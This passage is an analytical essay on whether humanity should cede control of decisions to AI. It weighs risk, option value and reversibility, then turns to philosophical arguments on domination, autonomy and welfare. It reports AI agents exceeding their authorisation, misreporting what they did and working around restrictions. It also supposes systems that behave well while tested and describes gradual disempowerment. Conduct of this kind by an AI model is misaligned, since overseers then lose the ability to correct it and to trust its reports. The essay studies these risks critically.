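The blog post also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. Its author writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better on every count. In the author's view, such an AI could "increase our effective control of the situation", and refusing to hand decisions to it could be "a grave mistake".

Effective control here means reliably getting the results one wants, which is the half of Chin and colleagues' definition that favours ceding control. The argument for ceding control is strongest where human error is deadly. A government that insists on managing a pandemic or a nuclear crisis itself may get millions of people killed, and we would miss those deaths if we counted only AI's mistakes.

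In the inequality, this would mean that *b*, the benefit people would get from AI under human control, is lower than it looks. The first numerical example set *b* at 70, so ceding control was worthwhile only if *p* was below 7.5%. If human mismanagement lowered *b* to 50, the limit would rise to 50/400, or 12.5%.

A co-author of the paper replied in the comments below the post by asking whom the AI systems would be aligned to. He argued that if a government's systems served the state as an institution, ministers would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the country would move from a republic towards a dictatorship. He compared the first case to the British monarchy, where the tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name but the king no longer has much say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that the way English kings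 lost their power resembles a violent takeover more than a gradual drift. Charles I was executed after losing a war, and Parliament later drove out James II.

The post's author was not persuaded either, and asked why officials who saw themselves losing power wouldn't adjust the AI's goals. Officials could do that under bounded delegation, but not after ceding control. Much of the post's case also depends on people keeping control, because it relies on them owning the wealth, holding the offices and using truthful AI advisers to push for decisions that are good for them. That is a strong argument for letting AI make far more decisions than it does now, as long as people can still overrule it. It supports an irreversible handover only if the AI is so well aligned that people will never need to overrule it.

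### What evidence of alignment would be enough?

To justify that last step, developers would need to show that the system would behave as well unwatched as it does in tests, and that this would hold for decades, through changes of circumstance and in any successor systems it might help design. Kulveit and colleagues would add that many well-behaved systems can still produce a bad result together if competition between their owners pushes people aside.

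Developers' evidence so far falls well short of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It cites experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, and direct tests of the models in question. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, also warns that their behaviour might not always match it.

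In 2026 developers also reported that their AI agents sometimes exceeded their authority. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model also misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at respecting users' limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact. OpenAI could still keep Astra off the market after finding a fault, which shows why the power to correct AI has instrumental value now. These cases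 don't show that a future system would betray the people who depended on it.

It would be hard to show through testing alone that *p* is below the limits worked out above. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is under 6%, one needs about 50 independent trials without a failure. A hospital can easily run that many trials of a diagnostic system, but nobody can permanently hand over 50 countries to see what happens. Testing 50 copies of one model would not count as 50 independent trials, because the copies would share the same flaws. Most of the evidence would have to come from something other than testing, such as a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings.

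### The value of waiting

Since better evidence may come, people can wait before deciding whether to cede control to AI. Economists studied the value of waiting in the 1970s, for decisions about nature. A government that floods a valley for a dam cannot get the valley back if it later learns how valuable it was, but a government that waits can still build the dam next year. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) showed that this difference gives extra value to keeping the decision open. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when people are uncertain about the outcome, the step is irreversible, and waiting gives them a chance to learn.

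All three could hold for ceding control to AI. Suppose a system is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. Relative to keeping control, ceding it to a good system gains 100 and ceding it to a bad one loses 200. Control has no intrinsic value in this example. The expected value of ceding control now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, so someone who had to decide today should cede it.

Now suppose people can run a trial first. The delay reduces the gain from a good system by 10, to 90. If the trial reveals whether the system is good, people cede control only if it is.

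| Choice | Good system (0.8) | Bad system (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cede control at once | 100 | −200 | 40 |
| Trial that reveals the truth | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Trial that catches half of the bad cases | 90 | −100 on average | 52 |
| Trial that teaches nothing | 90 | −200 | 32 |

A perfect trial raises the value from 40 to 72. A trial that catches half of the bad cases still yields 12 more than ceding control at once. If a trial provides no information, people make the same decision later, and the delay lowers the value by 8.

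Two different numbers in this example are called option value, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they relate. Arrow and Fisher's version is the value of learning for someone who is already waiting, which is 72 − 32 = 40. The economists Dixit and Pindyck's version, developed for business investments, is the net advantage of waiting after subtracting the 8 lost by delaying, which is 72 − 40 = 32. The second number is the one that matters for deciding whether to wait.

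How long is it worth waiting? Let *d* be the cost of delay and *c* the share of bad cases that the trial catches. Waiting is better if

0.8 × (100 − *d*) − 40 × (1 − *c*) > 40

which simplifies to *d* < 50*c*. If the trial is perfect, people should accept a delay that costs up to 50, half of the whole gain. If it catches half of the bad cases, the limit is 25. A trial that costs 10 has to catch more than a fifth of them to be worth running.

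Being able to run a trial first can also strengthen the case for ceding control. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of failure, ceding control was worth 60 and keeping it was worth 70, so keeping it was better. Suppose a trial always showed correctly whether ceding control would turn out well, and had no downsides. People could then cede control in the nine cases out of ten that turn out well and keep it in the tenth, which is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97. Someone who refuses to cede control today can therefore consistently support research that might make it safe later.

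But *c* may be low for the failures that matter most. A trial mainly shows how the system behaves while people can still correct it. A system that recognised that it was being tested could behave well until the trial ended. The slow failures that Kulveit and colleagues describe might not appear for decades. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful, arguing that if the harm builds up gradually, people will understand it better as it develops and can use powerful AI to respond. But they would have to notice the harm in time, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle losses of human control might escape detection until people have already ceded authority.

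Waiting also harms people. The 10 lost to a delay could stand for families who stay poor for several more years and may have had no say in the decision. A country also may not be able to keep waiting. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if one country waits while others hand their economies to AI and grow faster, the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least power. The waiting country could then feel forced to follow before its trial was finished.

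### When a reversible step becomes irreversible

People can also learn by starting now while keeping the ability to reverse the decision. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when people can develop land gradually instead of all at once. Bounded delegation is a partial step of this kind. Suppose it brings the full gain of 100 if the system is good, and that people can switch off a bad system before it does serious harm, at a loss of *s*. They will switch it off only if *s* is less than the 200 they would lose by leaving it on, and in that case the value of starting at once is 80 − 0.2*s*.

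| Cost of switching off, *s* | Value of starting at once |
|---|---|
| 20 | 76 |
| 40 | 72 |
| 100 | 60 |
| 200 or more | 40 |

If switching the system off causes a loss of only 20, starting at once is worth more than even the perfect trial, which was worth 72. Once the loss reaches 200, people would keep a bad system rather than switch it off. Their legal right to switch it off then adds no value, and starting at once is worth only 40, the same as if they had given up control at the beginning.

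Dependence drives *s* up. Some of it comes from success, because the better the system works, the harder it is to justify paying for the old offices and staff as a backup. Some starts before the system arrives, through what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, students stop training for it and firms stop hiring beginners, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the switch to AI look necessary. In ten years, a welfare ministry might find that no university still teaches benefit administration.

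People may also lose the ability to tell that anything is wrong. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues, as a prediction rather than a measured result, that each decision made without human involvement weakens an institution's judgement, until people still have their votes and formal authority but can no longer contest what the AI decides.

So people should regularly check how difficult and expensive it is to switch off the AI, which is easier to measure than *p*. Once a year, a welfare ministry could take its AI system offline for a week and pay people by another route. If the exercise gets more expensive every year, or the ministry starts postponing it because too many families would miss a payment, the ministry is giving up control even though no law has changed and nobody has decided to do so.

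## Would losing control be bad even if the AI were benevolent?

Suppose a welfare ministry could never switch off its AI system, but the system would always be kind and competent and keep its promises. The chance that ceding control goes wrong, *p*, would be zero, and the only argument left for keeping control would be its intrinsic value, *a*. In the first numerical example, where ceding control brought 100 and keeping it brought 70, removing the risk of failure raises the break-even value of *a* from 10 to 30.

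Nobody knows how to build a benevolent AI, but whether losing control to one would be bad still matters for real decisions. Luck (2024) shows why in *Freedom, AI and God* by comparing ceding control to boarding a plane. Most people will board even though the plane might crash, because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended with their release after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without asking about the odds of a crash. Likewise, if life under a benevolent AI would be worse than life under human control, making AI safer would not be enough to justify ceding control.

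### The pets of a kind owner

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the AI treated us kindly.

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, even if the other uses it kindly. In an example from his *Domination and Subordination* (2026), an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets the worker say anything. Pettit thinks the employer dominates the worker even though nobody interferes, because the worker speaks only by the employer's permission.

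Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered premises. In simplified form, they are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if no agent dominates them.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices arbitrarily, meaning that they have no reliable way to control its interference.
4. A superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, could interfere in this way even if it was friendly.

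It follows that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered with people only for their own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. On Pettit's account, a government can make laws without dominating its citizens only if they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow accepts that an AI might ask people what they wanted and then do it. But if they changed their minds and the AI disagreed, they could not stop it.

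Sparrow thinks people would be unfree under an AI that could harm them, even if it never wished to. To preserve their freedom, engineers would have to design the AI so that it could not form such a wish. He doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence like that, and he warns that an AI with fixed goals might hold on to an idea of people's interests that they had since abandoned. For example, a well-meaning AI might keep paying farmers to stay on their land after their children had decided to move to the city, which would not help the children.

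Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people to flatter a superintelligence much as cats and dogs try to please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while they worry about how it will react. These would be real harms, but a benevolent AI would not cause them if people knew it would always be kind, because they would have no reason to flatter it. Any loss that remained would come from the AI's power alone.

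The argument also covers AI systems much less capable than a superintelligence, because people who hand control to a system can no longer stop it in practice. But Pettit requires a dominating party to be an agent, which he defines as something that can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of the world. It must also be aware of its power to interfere. A planning system that runs a national economy would probably qualify, but a payment formula would not. Under bounded delegation, people can suspend the system, so they keep a check on its power.

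Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should give up their freedom and agree to become AI's pets, but he says the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed". For him, then, *a* is large, but some benefits could perhaps exceed it.

### Could a good master be harmless?

Luck agrees that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. He applies Sparrow's reasoning to God, whom the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. People could not overthrow such a God or meet God as equals, even if God consulted them about everything. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to find this conclusion hard to accept, and suggests that they reject the premise that people should want to be completely free.

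The comparison will not persuade someone who would be glad to learn that no God exists. A believer could also say that God has a right to rule that an AI would lack. But Luck's second argument does not depend on religion. He imagines two futures in which AI-made technology slowly corrupts humanity. People come to fear that other civilisations will threaten their lives of luxury, so they decide to destroy those civilisations first. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops the attack. Luck says the second future is better, even though it is the only one in which the AI dominates people.

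He concludes that people should want to be "optimally" free. The right kind of master would give them as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to interfere when interfering was right.

Most people would probably agree with Luck about the two futures. But the AI in his example saves billions of other beings from a massacre, and protecting victims is a much stronger reason to override someone than raising that person's income. People accept that police may stop a murder, but few would let the police take over a household's finances because the police could manage the money better. The example therefore gives little support to ceding control to make people richer and healthier, except where human decisions seriously harm others. Climate change is arguably such a case, since today's voters can harm people who are not yet born.

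Luck also makes a comparison with parents, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children to some extent because children could not otherwise have the care and intimacy they need. But parents' power over a child normally ends when the child grows up, and courts can take it away sooner. Luck says that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and he does not argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself. He uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

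Neither example shows that people would lose nothing under a good master. Luck writes that the value of interfering "must be weighed against the cost of compromising our freedom", so he still counts lost freedom as a harm. He is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master. His argument reduces *a* in the inequality, but not to zero.

### Are citizens free from domination now?

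Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that, on Pettit's account, people are never free from domination. If so, they cannot lose this freedom by ceding control to AI.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could alone. If one is hostile and the other two refuse to help, the slave is safe only because of their goodwill. Simpson argues that this is just as true if all three are kind. He then describes a Dalit, a member of India's lowest social group, who takes water from a village well that higher castes also use. If one villager wants to attack him, the Dalit depends on the others not joining in. If all the villagers came to reject the caste system, he could fetch water without thinking of danger, but only their moral convictions would protect him. Pettit holds that convictions are not enough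 and that freedom requires external checks, such as laws that others enforce.

But any group of people might gang up on any one person, so it seems that everybody is always dominated. A state can protect people from each other, but its citizens must then be strong enough to control it, and citizens that strong could also turn on one person. The philosopher Niko Kolodny developed a similar objection in 2023.

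Pettit answers Kolodny by distinguishing two senses of "possible". It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone, as it is for the worker's employer. Or it may be possible *that* such an agent will come to exist, as when strangers who have never thought of acting together might one day do so. The person is dominated only in the first case. The second is a reason to worry if it is likely, but nobody yet has power over the person.

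He then explains how citizens can control a government without becoming a new master. A local council can make new plans as circumstances change, while the lifeguards it hires follow ready-made plans for a few situations, such as a swimmer caught in a current. Pettit thinks the people of a democracy are more like the lifeguards. They have shared plans for electing representatives, challenging laws in court and protesting in the streets, but none for persecuting a particular citizen. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together.

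This answer works well for the reformed village, where nobody has a plan to attack anyone, but less well where prejudice makes a plan unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of a homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The diners have never met, but each can expect the others to support throwing him out. So some citizens of today's democracies are probably less free in Pettit's sense than his account suggests.

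Even so, ceding control to AI could make things much worse in this respect. A ruling AI would already exist, could make its own plans and would not need to persuade any accomplices. Pettit also says that a citizen who loses a political decision, such as one to build a prison nearby, should have reason to see it as tough luck and not as the work of a hostile will. A benevolent AI would have no hostile will, but the citizen's assurance is supposed to come from a system that people control together and share in equally, and they would lose that system if they ceded control.

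Pettit's account is harder to apply if control passes to thousands of separate AI systems, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because there might be no single agent with power over everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit and his allies say that only agents can dominate, while Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan argue that social structures can too.

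Kolodny's own view gives much less reason to object to a benevolent AI. He thinks the main wrong is *subordination*, being ranked below another person. Pettit points out that goodwill can end subordination but not domination. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. If he had complete goodwill towards her, Kolodny's complaint would disappear, but Pettit's would remain until the law changed. Kolodny also holds that only natural persons can subordinate each other. An AI is not a natural person, so on his account it might rule everyone without making anyone inferior. And if nobody could influence it, nobody would have more influence than anyone else. Kolodny allows that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but he finds inferiority more clearly so.

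Philosophers who agree that slavery is wrong can disagree about whether a benevolent AI in control of humans would wrong anyone, depending on what they think makes slavery wrong. If its main evil is the master's unchecked power, giving up control to an AI recreates that evil, but it might not if the main evil is that one human being ranks below another.

### Happy slaves and guardians

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) takes a stronger position than Sparrow. He also assumes that AI would act in humanity's best interests, but claims that no reward could adequately compensate people for losing their autonomy. He lists this claim among his assumptions and supports it with two analogies.

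The first is the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South claimed that the people they enslaved were happy, and that food, shelter and education made up for their lack of freedom. Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and replied that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy.

Douglass's reply shows that the owners were wrong about the facts. Enslaved people were beaten, forced to work and separated from their families, so they never received the happy lives that were supposed to compensate them. We therefore cannot learn from their suffering whether a real reward would have been enough. The imagined AI does not abuse people, and it does provide the good life. If Krook is right that unfree people cannot be happy, even a kind AI could not deliver all it promised. That would lower *B*, the benefit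 of ceding control, rather than raise *a*.

A fairer test would be to imagine a slave whose owner was always gentle and gave them a comfortable life. Most people would still call that slavery wrong, which suggests that lacking freedom is bad even when it causes no suffering. But the owner also treats a human being as property and as an inferior, and either could explain why people object. An AI that ran a country's welfare benefits need not treat people in either way.

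Krook's second analogy is conservatorship, in which a court takes away a person's power to make decisions about money, property and daily life and gives it to a guardian. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, with her father in charge, while she continued to tour and perform. In June 2021 she told the court, "I just want my life back." Her allegation that she had been forced to have a contraceptive device angered fans. Krook thinks AI could in effect place all of humanity under a conservatorship, making better decisions about people's careers, finances and love lives than they would make themselves.

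Spears's case is poor evidence about a benevolent ruler, because she objected to her conservatorship and described serious mistreatment. Krook uses the case to illustrate the *feeling* of disempowerment, which people under the imagined AI might never have. A court could also end the conservatorship, whereas no court could give people back control they had ceded to AI.

Conservatorship law supports Krook better than the case does. Courts generally treat conservatorship as a last resort. They don't appoint a guardian for every adult who invests badly or marries the wrong person, even though a sensible guardian might improve many of those lives. One explanation is that adults are entitled to make their own mistakes, which would give autonomy intrinsic value. Another is that guardians are often selfish or mistaken, which would make its value instrumental. Both explanations are probably partly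 right, but only the first would apply to a perfect guardian.

How much autonomy people lost would also depend on how the AI acted on its benevolence. Krook describes a self-driving car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. An AI that treated people like this in every part of life would leave them very little autonomy. An equally benevolent AI might warn the owner about the roads and then drive to the party. It could run the welfare system but leave families to live as they liked, so the loss would be to collective self-government rather than to their autonomy.

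People could still lose autonomy even if the AI forbade them nothing. Krook cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show that confidence in AI weakened their skills. But if a capacity needs practice, people could lose it by relying on an assistant that was always right. To prevent this, a benevolent AI would have to leave some decisions to people even when it could make better ones.

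Krook therefore gives reasons to think that autonomy matters in itself, but not that it matters more than any possible reward. Neither analogy supports the claim that no amount of income or health could make up for a loss of autonomy.

### Aristocrats and grown-up children

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) questions whether human disempowerment has to be bad. He distinguishes violent from peaceful disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, humans end up with a much smaller share of wealth and decision-making power, but AI systems do not attack or impoverish them, and people keep at least some of their rights.

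Barnett suggests that humans might lose their dominance to AI and still live better than before, drawing on a historical parallel from another writer. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners dominated most societies. Over the next one or two centuries, they lost most of their political and economic importance. Many aristocrats still prospered, some by investing in industry, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

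The parallel shows that a group can lose relative power and stay comfortable, but it is weaker evidence about whether losing power is bad in itself. Much of what the aristocrats lost was power over other people, such as their tenants, which they arguably should never have had. Bales made a similar point when he contrasted a dictator's loss of control with a democracy's. The aristocrats could also still go to court and hold office in the new order, while people who ceded control to AI would have no such say in how it governed them.

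Lukas Finnveden, in a comment on Barnett's essay, doubts that the parallel works even as economics. Ordinary people gained wealth relative to aristocrats by earning wages. He argues that AI systems probably could not do this, because developers could make huge numbers of copies with many different motivations, and some would work for just enough to cover their running costs. This competition would push AI wages down to subsistence. Employers would also prefer AI systems that did what they were told, if these were available. Finnveden expects human wages to collapse eventually as well, but humans would begin with all the wealth.

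Barnett replied that AI systems might earn more than subsistence early on, while their labour was still scarce, and perhaps for longer if regulation made new systems expensive to create. That is possible, but it depends on a temporary shortage or on rules that people choose to keep. If Finnveden is right, AI systems could not gain power by earning wealth, which is the mechanism that made the historical transfer of wealth gradual and largely voluntary. They would need to get power some other way, such as through people deliberately handing it over. Finnveden's objection does not show that peaceful disempowerment would harm people.

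Barnett also makes a moral argument that does not depend on the aristocracy. He asks why people should let a child grow up to be free and perhaps powerful, yet deny the same to an equally sophisticated AI merely because it is not biological. He imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and forcibly rewrite its preferences whenever it wants something else. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks controlling advanced AI might be wrong for the same reason.

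If he is right, keeping control wrongs AI systems, which the inequality does not yet include. Suppose this wrong is as bad as losing 10 units of benefit. Keeping control is then worth 60 instead of 70, and the break-even value rises from 30 to 40, so people would have to value their own control more highly to justify keeping it.

But Barnett's argument rests on his view that advanced AI systems will probably have rich preferences and may well be conscious. Another commenter, Guillaume Corlouer, replied that a system could have sophisticated abilities without any experience, in which case its preferences might not matter morally. Nobody has a test that could settle this. Even Barnett wants AI systems to gain legal freedoms cautiously and step by step, and he expects the law to restrict them if they behave dangerously, as it restricts human adults. A grown-up child is free to leave home and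 start a business but not to rule their parents. AI systems could likewise have a claim to that kind of freedom without a claim to unchecked power over people.

### Who lives people's lives?

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick used a thought experiment to ask whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel. He imagined an "experience machine" that could give someone any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug in. They want to *do* things as well as experience doing them, and they want to be a certain kind of person, but someone in the tank would not actually write a novel or be brave or kind.

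If Nozick is right, a life can lack something even if the person living it never notices. People who felt perfectly content under AI rule could then still have lost something, which removes one objection to valuing control for its own sake.

A benevolent AI, however, would change the real world rather than put people in tanks. Its vaccines would work, and people's children and friends would be real. It is more like another device Nozick mentioned, a "result machine" that would bring about in the real world whatever results its user would have produced. He found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines. Suppose one country ends extreme poverty after twenty years of political argument and reform, and another gets the same result in the same time from an AI that its citizens cannot overrule. Families in both countries are equally well fed, but only the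 first country's citizens have achieved this together.

For a family that can now afford to eat, that achievement is probably worth much less than the food. Authorship can also be a reason to accept the AI's help. A girl who stays in school because of a cash transfer may go on to write a novel or start a clinic, and those achievements will be her own. AI rule could therefore leave individuals with more achievements of their own and the nation as a whole with fewer. In a country of millions, each citizen already has only a small part in national decisions, which limits how much personal authorship they could lose.

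The standard reply to Nozick is that people reject the machine partly because of *status quo bias*, a preference for whatever they already have. To test this, philosophers reverse the question. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in an experience machine. They could stay or return to a real life they knew nothing about. About half chose to stay. If contact with reality were all that mattered, nearly everyone should have left. But many chose to leave, so bias may not fully explain people's resistance to the machine. Some of those who stayed may also have wanted to avoid an unknown life or to keep the people they loved.

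The same reversal can test how much people value control over AI. Someone who refuses to cede control for a gain of 30 must think control is worth more than 30 in itself. Now suppose their grandparents ceded control, the AI has governed kindly ever since, and people have one chance to take control back, at a cost of 30. If the same person would leave the AI in charge, they must think control is worth less than 30. Unless the change would be costly or dangerous, at least one of these choices reflects attachment to the existing arrangement rather than the intrinsic value of control.

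## Can the value of control be compared with lives and incomes?

Asking whether someone would give up control for a gain of 30 assumes that self-government and household income can be measured on one scale. Some philosophers think they can, some rank one above the other, and some deny that the two can be ranked at all.

Suppose AI systems would lift a billion people out of extreme poverty who would otherwise stay in it, but only if people everywhere gave up collective self-government. People would keep their personal freedoms, such as choosing a job, a religion or a spouse. They could discuss politics but no longer change the laws and institutions they lived under. Suppose for now that the systems are certain to honor these terms, so *p*, the chance that ceding control goes wrong, is zero.

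### Counting only welfare

*Welfarism* is the view that only how well individuals fare can make one outcome better than another. Bramble's *Welfarism* distinguishes a pure form, in which only people's levels of well-being count, from impure forms that also count things such as how equally well-being is spread. Under the pure form, losing self-government is bad only if it makes someone's life worse.

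Losing control over AI might make people worse off even if nobody noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. On hedonist theories, only pleasure and pain matter, so contented people lose nothing under AI rule. On desire theories, a good life is one in which people get what they want, so everyone who wants a say in the laws loses something. On objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and a share in self-government could be one of those things. A welfarist can therefore set *a*, the intrinsic value of control, above zero, though a large enough gain in welfare will outweigh it.

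How large? Say that leaving extreme poverty improves a person's life by 40 units a year and that losing self-government worsens it by *w* units a year. A billion people gain 40 each and all eight billion lose *w*, so the exchange is worthwhile if

40 × 1 billion > *w* × 8 billion

that is, if *w* is below 5. Welfarism does not automatically favour ceding control, because the loss falls on far more people than the gain does. The difference in duration can matter even more. If the same billion people would have escaped poverty thirty years later under human control, the gain lasts thirty years while the loss continues. Over 300 years with a constant population, the limit on *w* falls from 5 to 0.5, so a welfarist who thinks self-government adds even a little to each life could refuse.

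An impure welfarist might give more weight to people who are badly off. In the version where the poorest billion would otherwise have stayed poor, doubling the weight of everything that happens to them raises the limit from 5 to about 9.

The best argument for welfarism is that the alternative is hard to explain to a poor family. Bramble quotes the philosopher Simon Keller, who finds it troubling to make people worse off for a value that is "of no good to anyone". If ending self-government made nobody's life worse, refusing to give it up to end poverty would keep a billion people poor for something that benefits no one.

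Critics answer with cases in which something seems bad although it is bad for nobody. In one case Bramble describes, a generation unanimously decides to have no children, gets exactly what it wants and is the last generation of humans. Many people find this very bad, and they might also regret the end of human self-government even if every life went well. But the analogy is imperfect, because the last generation also prevents many good lives. Some welfarists can count that as a loss, and ceding control need not cause it.

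Welfarists also have to decide how to treat people who are not yet born. A change as large as ceding control to AI would affect when people have children, and so which children they have. Climate policy does this too. After a few generations, the population would consist of different people from those who would otherwise have lived. "Narrow" welfarists compare outcomes only for people who exist in both, so they cannot count what later generations lose by ceding control or what they gain from a cooler planet. "Wide" welfarists can count both, because they compare how well lives go, whoever lives them. A welfarist who credits AI with a better climate in 2150 must therefore also count whatever people in 2150 lose by having no say.

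### Rawls's priority of liberty

The philosopher John Rawls gave certain freedoms *lexical priority*, which means that no amount of a lower value can make up for a loss of a higher one. Words in a dictionary are ordered this way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) gives the basic liberties "absolute weight" against the public good. They are freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that come with the rule of law.

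Rawls says a government may not deny a group its political liberties on the grounds that the group might use them to block policies needed for growth, an example close to the carbon tax that voters keep repealing. The rule holds even if the people who lose the liberty also gain the income. Taking political power from everyone equally would not make AI rule acceptable either, because Rawls requires a "fully adequate" set of liberties as well as an equal one. On this reading, he would reject trading political liberty for income however many people it made richer.

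Rawls allows a government to limit one basic liberty for the sake of other basic liberties. If AI systems protected free speech and religion much better than elected governments did, that would be the kind of reason he accepts for limiting political liberty. He does not accept higher incomes as such a reason. He still wants the central part of each liberty protected, so the argument from free speech and religion would hardly justify abolishing political liberty. Giving AI limited authority is easier to defend, because Rawls distinguishes restricting a liberty from regulating it, as rules of order regulate a debate so that everyone can be heard. A parliament that lets AI make daily decisions, and can withdraw that authority, arguably only regulates how citizens use their political power.

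Another condition matters more for people in extreme poverty. Rawls gives liberty priority only under "reasonably favorable conditions", in which a society has the institutions and wealth to make the liberties effective. *Types of Justice* (2018) quotes his later remark that a principle requiring society to meet basic needs may come before the liberty principle. According to *Basic needs, principle of* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015), his main work, *A Theory of Justice*, contains no such principle, although he believed that its rules on inequality would meet people's needs in all but the poorest societies.

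The ranking then puts basic needs first, basic liberties second and further gains in income third. A billion people in extreme poverty cannot meet their basic needs, so the theory now seems to require giving up some control over AI to end that poverty, although it earlier seemed to rule this out.

But Rawls puts basic needs first because people below a certain level of welfare and education "cannot take part in society as citizens". Permanently ending self-government to feed them would also take away their citizenship. A handover that people could reverse once everyone had enough to eat would fit his reasoning much better. His ranking also doesn't support ceding control if people could meet the same needs another way, for example if rich countries paid for the transfers. And once needs are met, further growth can't justify any loss of political liberty. Rawls also designed his principles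 for the citizens of a single society, whereas in this case people in rich democracies would give up their liberties largely for the benefit of people elsewhere.

Taylor (2003), in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, finds that Rawls's arguments for ranking liberty so high share a mistake. Rawls says, for instance, that equal liberties support people's self-respect by giving everyone the same standing in public life. Taylor replies that this makes the liberties very important but does not show that nothing can outweigh them. A very small restriction that applied to everyone would hardly damage anybody's standing. Rawls's argument is also weaker against AI rule than against rule by a few people, because AI rule need not place any citizen below another.

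Taylor thinks he can repair one of Rawls's arguments, which holds that free people's interest in being able to revise their own aims outranks all their other interests. The argument describes well what people lose when they cannot redirect an AI system after changing their minds. But Taylor's repair relies on a demanding idea of autonomy from Immanuel Kant, and he concedes that the repaired argument cannot support the priority of liberty in a political theory meant for people with many different moral outlooks. If someone would rather have clean water than the most complete freedom to revise their aims, the argument gives them no reason to change their mind.

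### A tiny chance of losing liberty

The case so far has assumed certainty. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) sets out a problem for strict priority once *p* is above zero. Suppose a policy would lift a billion people out of poverty but carries a small chance of ending self-government. Should someone who ranks liberty above any gain in income support it?

People who think no benefit can justify losing control could reject any policy that carries a chance of it, but almost every policy does. A payment system under bounded delegation might lead to a loss of control through a long series of accidents. Doing nothing might too, since poverty and unrest can bring down a democracy. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* shows the same difficulty in expected value calculations. The simplest way to make a loss outweigh every possible gain is to treat it as infinitely bad, but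 an infinite loss stays infinite when multiplied by any positive probability. In Smith's example, a doctor can cure a dying patient with any of three drugs, which have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of causing a fatal reaction. The third is obviously the right choice, but all three come out as infinitely bad, so the calculation cannot rank them.

People who rank liberty above other goods could instead apply that ranking only when a loss of liberty is certain. But no such loss is ever quite certain, so the ranking would never affect a decision.

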